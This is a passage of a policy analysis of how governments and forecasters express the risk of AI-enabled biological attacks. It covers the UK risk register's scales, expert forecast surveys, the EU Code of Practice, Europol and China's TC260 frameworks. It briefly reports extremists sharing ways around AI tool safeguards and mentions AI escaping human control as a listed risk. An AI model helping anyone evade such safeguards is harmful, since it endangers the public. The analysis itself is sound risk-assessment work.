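These are better signs than another high test score, because each concerns the step from advice to physical work. But they are less clear than the sign in Cambodia, which had a definite event and a baseline. In the first two rows, officials would notice the sign by taking the proposed action, so they would have to act before seeing it. Panjabi similarly complains that the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement signed in October 2026, leaves companies largely free to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

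*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* (June 2026) suggests adding levels between Anthropic's two thresholds, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Anthropic already adds safeguards before a model has clearly crossed a threshold, so the new levels would mainly require it to explain why. They would also be more useful to officials than a single verdict, as long as Anthropic reported which bottleneck had changed and for whom.

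A larger laboratory trial with current models could settle much of the argument over whether AI can make up for novices' lack of laboratory skill. If three times as many novices completed the tasks with AI as without it, sceptics could no longer treat laboratory work as a reliable barrier. If the trial again found little difference, it would be hard to keep citing written tests as evidence that AI makes novices dangerous.

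None of Panjabi's signs provides evidence about motive, but other sources could. AI companies could publish how many private individuals, as opposed to scientists at institutions, keep seeking help with weapons after a refusal. Police and courts could record what stopped each failed biological plot: a lack of knowledge, a failed experiment, missing materials, a change of mind or an arrest. Even a dozen such cases would help show which of the two invented countries is closer to the real world.

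## How do assessments express severity and very small probabilities?

The chance that a biological attack kills a very large number of people in any one year is probably small, and an official would have trouble putting it into words even with good evidence about attackers' motives. The UK's probability yardstick has a single term, "remote chance", for everything from 0 to 5%. If the risk rose from one in 10,000 to one in 25, a 400-fold increase, an analyst would correctly call it a "remote chance" both before and after.

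For most intelligence questions this does little harm. A minister who asks whether a foreign government will fall next month has no use for the difference between 1% and 3%. The difference matters when the event would be a catastrophe, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a certain attack would kill one million people, and that better AI raises its annual probability from 0.1% to 0.3%. The expected number of deaths per year is

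before: 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

after: 0.003 × 1,000,000 = 3,000.

Annual probabilities of 0.1% and 0.3% are both a "remote chance", but if an attack would kill a million people, a rise from the first to the second adds 2,000 expected deaths a year. Expected deaths are an average over many imagined years. At 0.3%, about 997 years in every thousand would pass without an attack, and a million people would die in each of the other three.

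### How the National Risk Register divides small probabilities

The UK's National Risk Register has a finer scale for low probabilities. The 2026 edition plots 95 risks on a matrix of likelihood against impact, each scored from 1 to 5. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) shows how the likelihood scores correspond to the yardstick and gives example death tolls for the impact scores. The two scales are independent, so a risk can score 1 on one and 5 on the other.

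| Score | Likelihood | Yardstick term | Impact | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Over 25% | "Unlikely" up to "almost certain" | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 |
| 4 | 5–25% | Highly unlikely | Significant | 201–1,000 |
| 3 | 1–5% | Remote chance | Moderate | 41–200 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Remote chance | Limited | 9–40 |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Remote chance | Minor | 1–8 |

In the UK's National Risk Register, likelihood is the chance that the reasonable worst-case scenario happens at least once within two years for attacks, or within five years for everything else. Officials split "remote chance" into three scores and gave everything above 25% a single score, because nearly all the disasters on the register are improbable. This can produce odd labels. The guide to the 2026 edition calls the 5–25% likelihood of a pandemic "High", while the register calls the same band "highly unlikely" for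 a cyber attack on data centres, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

The invented attack does change its score on this scale. Over two years, its probability is

before: 1 − (1 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.1999%

after: 1 − (1 − 0.003)² ≈ 0.599%,

so it moves from score 1 to score 2. But this is luck, because the first figure is only just under the 0.2% boundary. If the annual risk had started at 0.11% and tripled to 0.33%, the two-year figures would have been 0.22% and 0.66%, and the score would have been 2 both times. The lowest band also has no floor. A hundredfold rise from 0.0005% to 0.05% a year would not show at all.

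The difference in periods also makes an accident look more likely than an attack with the same annual probability. A laboratory accident with the same annual probabilities as the invented attack would have a five-year probability of about 0.5% before the change and 1.5% after it, which are scores 2 and 3. The common scale therefore allows only a rough comparison, although the government says that it allows "like-for-like comparison".

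The impact score would be 5 throughout, provided that more than 1,000 of the dead were in the UK, since the scores mainly reflect domestic harm. An attack that killed 1,001 people in the UK would also score 5, as would COVID-19, which the 2023 edition associated with more than 200,000 UK deaths, as The Record reported. The top impact band has no upper limit and the bottom likelihood band has no lower limit, so a very rare and very deadly attack falls in the corner of the matrix where both scores are least informative.

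### The ratings for CBRN attacks and pandemics

The register has three entries for CBRN attacks, by size, and one for a pandemic. Their positions on the 2025 and 2026 matrices give these ratings:

| Risk | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger-scale CBRN attacks | 1–5%, catastrophic | Apparently under 1%, catastrophic |
| Medium-scale CBRN attacks | 5–25%, moderate | 1–5%, significant |
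| Smaller-scale CBRN attacks | 5–25%, limited | 5–25%, limited |
| Pandemic | 5–25%, catastrophic | 5–25%, catastrophic |

The 2026 likelihood for larger attacks is inferred from their position on the chart. They are to the left of (less likely than) a national power outage, which is to the left of a pandemic at 5–25%, so they must be in one of the two lowest bands. The guide does not explain the drop, saying only that further evidence has "strengthened" several of the terrorism and state-threat assessments.

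A pandemic looks much more probable than a larger CBRN attack, even after adjusting for the different assessment periods. The pandemic's five-year likelihood of 5–25% is equivalent to about 1–5.6% a year, whereas the attack's two-year likelihood of under 1% is equivalent to less than about 0.5% a year. The pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. It concerns an unknown pathogen and is scored over the five-year period used for non-malicious risks, so it is not an estimate of deliberate release.

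The CBRN ratings are harder to interpret because the government groups its most sensitive risks and publishes only the average score of each group. The CBRN entries appear to be such groups, because they have plural names and no individual scenarios. Suppose one entry combines four attacks with likelihood scores of 1 for biological, 3 for chemical, and 2 each for radiological and nuclear, which average 2. If AI made the biological attack five times as likely, its score might rise to 2, but the average would rise only to 2.25 and the published score would still round to 2.

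The reasonable worst case may also leave out events that people worry about, such as an attack that starts a pandemic. Officials discard "highly unlikely variations" of each risk before scoring it, but the register's account of its method gives no probability threshold for doing so. Discarding them is sensible for emergency planners, who need a scenario they can prepare for, but it makes the register a poor guide to the most extreme outcomes.

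### Does AI affect the ratings?

AI may raise the score of a malicious risk, but nobody outside government can see by how much. Officials score these risks by weighing the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets. AI could increase attackers' capability, and officials have to take it into account for every entry. The guide's only example is cyber attacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. The 2025 edition's examples were misinformation and economic competitiveness.

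AI has no likelihood or impact score of its own. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI, a Cabinet Office minister pointed to AI's inclusion among the chronic risks, according to Parallel Parliament.

The published rating for larger CBRN attacks combines any effect of AI with other influences, which may include better intelligence or a redefined scenario. AI could have raised the rating while these lowered it by more. The apparent fall in the rating is therefore not evidence that AI has made such attacks less likely, or that officials think it has.

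### "Significant", "severe" and "catastrophic"

Severity words cause less trouble than probability words when a document defines them, but the definitions don't match.

| Term | Where it appears | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Significant" risk | UK's 2023 annex on AI | Undefined |
| "Significant" impact | UK National Risk Register | For example, 201–1,000 deaths, or a cost in billions of pounds |
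| "Catastrophic" impact | UK National Risk Register | For example, over 1,000 deaths, or a cost in tens of billions of pounds |
| "Severe harm" | OpenAI's safety framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| "Severe" threat | UK terrorism threat level | An attack is highly likely |

In 2023, the UK government wrote twice that the "aggregate risk is significant". The risk register defines "significant" only as a band of impact, not for a risk that combines likelihood and impact. The register's guide also uses the word loosely, listing pandemics among the "most significant risks" even though their impact is one step above "significant".

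An attack that killed 3,000 people would be "severe" under OpenAI's definition and "catastrophic" on the British government's risk register. One that killed 600 would be "significant" on the register and would probably fall short of OpenAI's definition of "severe". On the terrorism threat scale, "severe" describes how likely an attack is, regardless of the harm it would cause, so the threat level could be severe because police expect a knife attack.

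The register's definitions are the most useful of these, although a single label may not show which kind of harm officials expect. Officials score each risk on seven dimensions, including deaths, economic damage, disruption to services and harm to the environment, and then combine the results, so a "catastrophic" rating doesn't necessarily mean that they expect more than 1,000 deaths.

### An estimate from outside government

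No official document gives a probability for an AI-enabled biological catastrophe, but the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

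The forecast event was a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. This definition is clearer than any in the official documents, but it does not require AI to play a part. The researchers measured AI's contribution by asking how the forecast would change if AI passed certain tests by early 2026.

| Condition | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
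| AI matches a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. All four figures count as a "remote chance". For an event that kills at least 100,000 people, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The safeguards in the last row are measures to stop people from tricking AI models into giving dangerous answers, and a legal duty on DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these would remove most of the added risk.

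Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Later evidence suggests that the experts' forecast is not now 1.5%, despite this result.

In August 2025, after o3's result, the team behind the laboratory trial with 153 novices approached the institute, which ran a second survey for them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median for a similar event in 2028 was still 0.3%. This event was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage and explicitly included laboratory accidents. The two surveys had different respondents, so the comparison is rough. But people seem to expect a test result to matter more when they imagine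 it in advance than after it has happened. The respondents to the second survey may have decided that the virology test was less relevant to attacks than it had sounded.

A quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter at 1% or higher, a 200-fold difference between the quartiles. A malicious risk on the UK register would score 1 at the lower figure and 3 at the higher one, but both figures fall under "remote chance" on the yardstick.

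After learning that AI had made no clear difference in the trial, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecasts, nine raised them and 30 made no change. The median fell to 0.2%, and the forecasts moved closer together. The forecasters' median would be 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices with AI completed the central tasks, compared with 5% without it. So in their view, a fivefold increase in the completion rate would roughly double the risk, presumably because laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles.

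Righetti separately estimated the probability of a narrower event, an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. The model multiplies estimates of how many people could make a suitable virus, how many would try, how often others would stop them and how bad the result would be. It gives an annual probability of 0.15% without further advances in AI. This rises to 1.0% if AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti plotted this increase on the UK's risk matrix, where the attack moves into a more worrying category.

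The range around the higher estimate, 0.15% to 13%, includes the original estimate. Eleven reviewers gave similar medians, 0.1% and 0.6%, but this is weaker support than it seems because they had read Righetti's reasoning first. Righetti also helped write the 2025 survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the five superforecasters among the reviewers because they had given high-quality answers to that survey.

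### Should governments publish such numbers?

The best argument for publishing the estimated likelihood of an AI-enabled biological attack is that the UK already publishes estimates for related risks. Since 2023, it has given a percentage band for the likelihood of larger chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* still adds that larger attacks "cannot be ruled out", which adds no information to the band. If officials can estimate the chance of a CBRN attack, they can presumably estimate the chance of a biological one and say whether AI has changed it.

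Ministers have also defended openness in general terms. The foreword to the 2025 register argues that people can scrutinise the assessments and challenge the government to act differently. A judgment of "remote chance" is difficult to challenge in this way. With a figure of 0.3%, a critic could object that it is ten times too high, and the two sides could look for the assumption they disagree about. In Righetti's model, the evidence is weakest on how many people would try and whether the pathogens they could make would spread, so more research would help most there.

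Critics can answer that the numbers are close to guesses. Righetti notes that two scholars who used similar models of nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions. Subject expertise does not seem to solve this problem. In the forecasts for the laboratory trial, the median virologist expected 40% of the novices with AI to finish the central tasks and the median superforecaster expected 16%, but 5% did. A government might therefore get a worse probability estimate from its best virologists than from good generalist forecasters.

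Official figures also carry more authority than survey figures. Some readers would take "0.3%" to mean that they can ignore the subject, and others might read an expected 3,000 deaths a year as a prediction that 3,000 people will die. Once the government had published a figure, its own experts might be reluctant to give a very different one.

A detailed breakdown of the probability should stay secret, because an attacker could learn from it which obstacle officials think is easiest to overcome. Security is a weaker reason to withhold the overall probability. It is hard to see how a terrorist could use that figure, particularly when a probability band for CBRN attacks is already public.

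On balance, governments should publish a range rather than a single figure. "Between 0.01% and 1% a year, with low confidence" would fairly describe much of the disagreement among forecasters and would still be more informative than "remote chance". Governments should also publish a definition of the event as exact as the institute's and a separate estimate of how much AI has contributed.

The risk might double over several years without moving outside such a range. To show the change, officials would have to ask the same people the same question for each edition and publish how many had raised their estimates, as Parry and colleagues did. A smaller step would be to plot biological attacks separately on the matrix instead of including them in the CBRN average.

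## How do the EU, China and other governments describe the threat?

No government has published a probability for an AI-enabled biological attack, but the European Union asks AI companies to estimate one for each of their most capable models. Chinese officials list biological weapons among the dangers of AI and mention non-experts, extremists and terrorists, while the EU's rules refer only to "malicious actors".

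### What companies must estimate under the EU's Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers who sign must assess four risks for each of their most capable models, whatever the evidence so far: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of human control, large-scale cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation.

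The CBRN entry covers accidents as well as attacks. A model could add to the risk by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved". The first is the usual worry about chatbots that give advice, and the second about design tools. The entry cites no studies or plots.

A risk can be on such a list without having been found probable. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups behind the chapter, and Anka Reuel, who helped write the sceptical *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, was vice-chair of another. Someone can doubt that the danger is large and still want companies to check for it. The Commission was just as non-committal in its press release. It said that some models "could carry systemic risks", including lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons, according to ASIS International, an association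 for security professionals.

The AI Act defines risk in terms of both probability and severity, so companies have to estimate both, but they can do so in almost any form. The European Commission gives three kinds of example: a single score such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of labels such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and a pair of numerical ranges, with the damage in euros. The instructions include no scale that ties "unlikely" to a percentage, so one company could use it to mean 30% and another 0.3%.

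The numerical form is much more useful. Suppose a company puts the yearly probability of an attack at 0.1–1% and the damage at €10–100 billion. The expected damage per year is then between

0.001 × €10 billion = €10 million

and

0.01 × €100 billion = €1 billion.

That is a very wide range, but an official could compare it with the cost of a safeguard. Nobody could do that with "moderate".

The estimate may also have little influence on whether a company releases a model. For CBRN, companies must define tiers of risk by what a model can do, much as Anthropic already did with its capability thresholds. Including probability in a tier's definition is optional. Companies must take their estimates into account when they decide whether the risk is acceptable, but the Commission does not set a probability above which the risk is unacceptable.

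Developers can test their models, but they are badly placed to estimate the probability of an attack because they know little about how many people want to carry one out. The Commission lists the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" among the factors that can raise the risk.

Developers know more about their own plans, and the Code also requires a forecast about those. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, and explain their assumptions. If a company gave a 30% chance of this happening by the end of the year, and it happened, the Brier score (lower is better) would be

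(0.30 − 1)² = 0.49,

compared with 0.25 for answering 50%. But the Commission also accepts a plain range of dates, which nobody can score this way unless the company states how confident it is in the range.

The Commission says companies should allow for errors in their assessments when they set safety margins, and one of its examples of what to consider is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Official texts on AI and biology rarely tell people to consider how accurate earlier judgments were.

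Companies can do less testing when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one. The older model can be one released before the Code if the company knows it well and has no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. Companies may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. Many small gains could add up without any single comparison showing it, as could also happen with comparisons like Reflection's between its model and Kimi K3.

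Companies send their estimates to the Commission's AI Office, which handles them under the AI Act's confidentiality rules. Each estimate covers only one company's model. If ten companies each put the yearly chance that their model contributes to an attack at 0.2%, and these chances were independent, the chance that at least one model contributes would be

1 − 0.998¹⁰ ≈ 0.02,

or 2%. In reality they would not be independent, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. The AI Office would need to consider the models together, and it is the only body that receives all the estimates. It could publish the overall range without naming any company.

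### What the EU's terrorism assessments describe

The EU's terrorism assessments describe much cruder attacks. The *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), from the EU's police agency Europol, counts 45 terrorist attacks in ten member states in 2025, and 486 arrests. Most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small cells using relatively simple methods. Europol found that terrorists and violent extremists had used AI to make propaganda and boost recruitment. Some users also shared ways of getting around the safeguards on AI tools.

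The European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026), a counter-terrorism plan, adds a more practical use: "Generative AI is abused to create instruction manuals for attacks." That sentence does not specify the kind of attack or whether anyone has successfully followed such a manual. The Commission also considers the overall terrorist threat high, based partly on confidential intelligence assessments, but that judgment covers all terrorism and gives no likelihood for a biological attack.

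A commentary in Defence24, a Polish defence news site, argues that Europol's latest report overlooked chemical and biological agents and paid too little attention to AI. It mentions evidence from Cambridge researchers that militants of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in West Africa, have used language models to plan operations and design bombs.

Europol compiles its report from what member states tell it about the past year's attacks, arrests and convictions. A danger that has produced few or no cases therefore gets little coverage, however serious it is. If the report omitted the threat of a biological attack, that would not mean Europol's analysts think one unlikely.

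The Code, by contrast, is meant to make companies look for dangers before anyone is hurt, and it invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. The difference between the Code and Europol's report therefore comes from their purposes and does not show that EU officials disagree about the evidence.

### China's two frameworks

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, works under the country's internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists the misuse of "dual-use items and technologies" among the real-world risks of AI. The committee warned that AI could pose serious risks by "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.

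The committee used a strong word, "greatly", but did not specify whether AI had already done this or how likely anyone was to attempt an attack. Its list of risks cites no research. Terrorism appears in a separate entry on crime, which mentions AI "teaching criminal techniques".

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that the drafters described progress in AI as "beyond expectation". They pointed to models that reason better and to small, capable open models that are easier to run.

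According to the new version, an AI model could gain dangerous knowledge because developers train models on very broad data, which may include the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and because some systems also look up documents while they answer. "If not effectively governed", these abilities could help extremists or terrorists acquire know-how and even make and use such weapons.

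The type of user causing concern had therefore changed, at least in the passage that Jiang quotes. "Non-experts" describes people by their skill, while "extremists or terrorists" describes them by their motive. These groups only partly overlap, since a terrorist may be a trained chemist and most non-experts would never hurt anyone.

TC260's first version already listed the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and proposed keeping sensitive data on these weapons out of training, though observers presented some of this as new in 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes a Chinese professor, Hong Yanqing, who credited version 2.0, released a year after the first, with bringing existential risks into policy, including this use of AI. The paper also describes the training-data measure in version 2.0. On weapons, version 2.0 mainly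 added an explanation of how models acquire and supply the relevant knowledge.

Version 2.0 uses the phrase "loss of control" for two different dangers. The first is "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to weapons, which means that governments can no longer keep the knowledge from the wrong people. The second is AI that escapes human control. Version 2.0 states that "it cannot be excluded" that AI might suddenly become far more intelligent and compete with humanity for control.

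In 2024, TC260 listed weapons under "real-world risks" and uncontrollable AI under "ethical risks". Neither passage describes an AI system that makes a biological weapon on its own initiative. Chinese officials' warnings that AI might escape human control are therefore not evidence of what they think about biological attacks.

Small differences in the English wording mean even less. Sheehan and Singer quote version 2.0 as warning that extremist groups and terrorists "may be able to acquire relevant knowledge". Jiang gives "could be exploited" in what appears to be the same passage. Neither "may" nor "could" implies a particular probability, and the choice between them may be the translator's.

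Version 2.0 also introduced five grades of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious". According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the grade depends on where people use an AI system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. These criteria do not include the probability of an attack.

Neither version is legally binding. Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace think version 2.0 is mainly for Chinese regulators and companies. The drafters released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN meetings that followed, and the first version had led to draft standards within four months. If they are right, the passage on weapons probably reflects real concern among Chinese experts rather than just a diplomatic gesture. But weapons are one of nearly 30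 risks in the document, and most of China's binding AI rules have been about politically sensitive content.

Chinese academics have also discussed the misuse of AI by terrorists with foreign experts. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("The misuse of AI by non-state actors and its impact on international security"; Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is a set of essays from Tsinghua University. It followed talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group. The introduction warns of serious risks to peace if terrorist groups or international criminal gangs misuse advanced AI. One essay considers whether China and the US can contain the danger. The essays are not government policy, but they suggest that experts from rival countries can discuss terrorist misuse.

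### The Trump–Xi summit

President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 gave the US and Chinese governments a chance to make a joint statement on the subject. On the day the leaders met at the White House, Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged them to start work on AI and biological weapons. He cited Anthropic's five cases and a Google report of a user who had tried to create a guide to developing a bioweapon.

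The announced results were about AI in general. The US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The ABC News article mentions Iran's nuclear programme and the chemicals used to make fentanyl, but no agreement on biological weapons.

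Xi and Trump may not have raised the subject, or they may have discussed it privately or left it for the new dialogue. In public, they disagreed about how far to restrict AI. Xi called for safeguards to keep it under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). We can't infer from these positions whether either leader thinks an AI-assisted biological attack is likely.

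The incident channel could still help with biological threats. If Chinese police found that a suspect had used an American model, for example, they would have someone to call. But the channel would mainly help after something has gone wrong. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the leaders left their competition over technology unresolved, which may make both sides reluctant to share their test results.

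### The texts side by side

Australia's government has published a short summary of the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. The summary gives cyber attacks as its example of malicious use and does not mention biology, which the report covers in seven pages. It presents its examples as real-world harms for which evidence is growing. Criminals have carried out many cyber attacks with AI's help, but nobody has publicly documented an AI-assisted biological attack, so cyber attacks were the natural example. The omission is not evidence that Australian officials think the biological risk is low.

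| Text | Feared actor | Capability | Likelihood | Evidence offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission, Code of Practice, 2025 | "Malicious actors" of any kind; also accidents | Making weapons easier to obtain or more harmful | Companies must estimate it | None for the CBRN entry; companies must supply their own |
| European Commission, ProtectEU, 2026 | Terrorists and violent extremists | Writing attack manuals | Only an overall terrorist threat, "high" | Police reports and confidential assessments |
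| Europol, 2026 | Mostly lone actors and small cells | Propaganda and recruitment | Only an overall terrorist threat, "high" | Cases from member states in 2025 |
| TC260, version 1.0, 2024 | Non-experts | Help with making, getting and using weapons | None | None in the list of risks |
| TC260, version 2.0, 2025, as quoted by Jiang | Extremists and terrorists | Supplying weapons knowledge | None | An explanation of how models acquire it |
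| Australian summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Malicious users | Cyber attacks, as an example | None | The international report |

The EU and China agree that AI could make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons easier to obtain, and both treat loss of human control over AI as a separate danger. The wording suggests that they did not reach the same conclusion independently. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed ten months before China's first framework was published, defined one class of powerful models partly by whether they could make it easier "for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons.

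TC260's sentence uses the same four verbs as the American definition, in the same order. Both texts next list the automated discovery of software flaws, with the same phrase about a "wide range of potential targets". The Chinese drafters very probably adapted the American definition. The EU Code's drafters also said they had taken "international approaches" into account. The agreement is therefore good evidence that officials read each other's documents, but weak evidence that each government assessed the danger independently.

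The EU and China differ most clearly over who has to estimate the likelihood, and this difference comes from the law. EU regulators need something they can check when a company wants to sell a model, so the Code requires each company to carry out and document an assessment. TC260 was writing guidance that officials and companies would later turn into detailed standards, so a list of hazards and grades was enough.

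None of the passages on AI and biological weapons names a state as the likely attacker, although all five biological cases that Anthropic published involved trained scientists, most of whom had some link to a state. The legal purpose of the texts partly explains this, because the EU can require a company to make its chatbot safer for the public, but that would not stop a foreign government from training its own model.

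Diplomacy probably explains the rest, because a government that names another as a likely user of AI to develop biological weapons is close to accusing it of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Paxton's worry about Chinese suspicions of the US is another reason to be careful with such accusations. Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders generally assume the worst about a rival's actions and that suspicion in one area spreads to others.

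Governments can discuss terrorists more easily than rival states, because no government has to defend terrorists. In the same 2024 document, TC260 was less reluctant to point to foreign states on other matters, warning that "certain countries" might use export restrictions to disrupt the supply of AI chips. If Chinese or European officials have judged how likely a rival state is to use AI for biological weapons, that judgment is probably classified.
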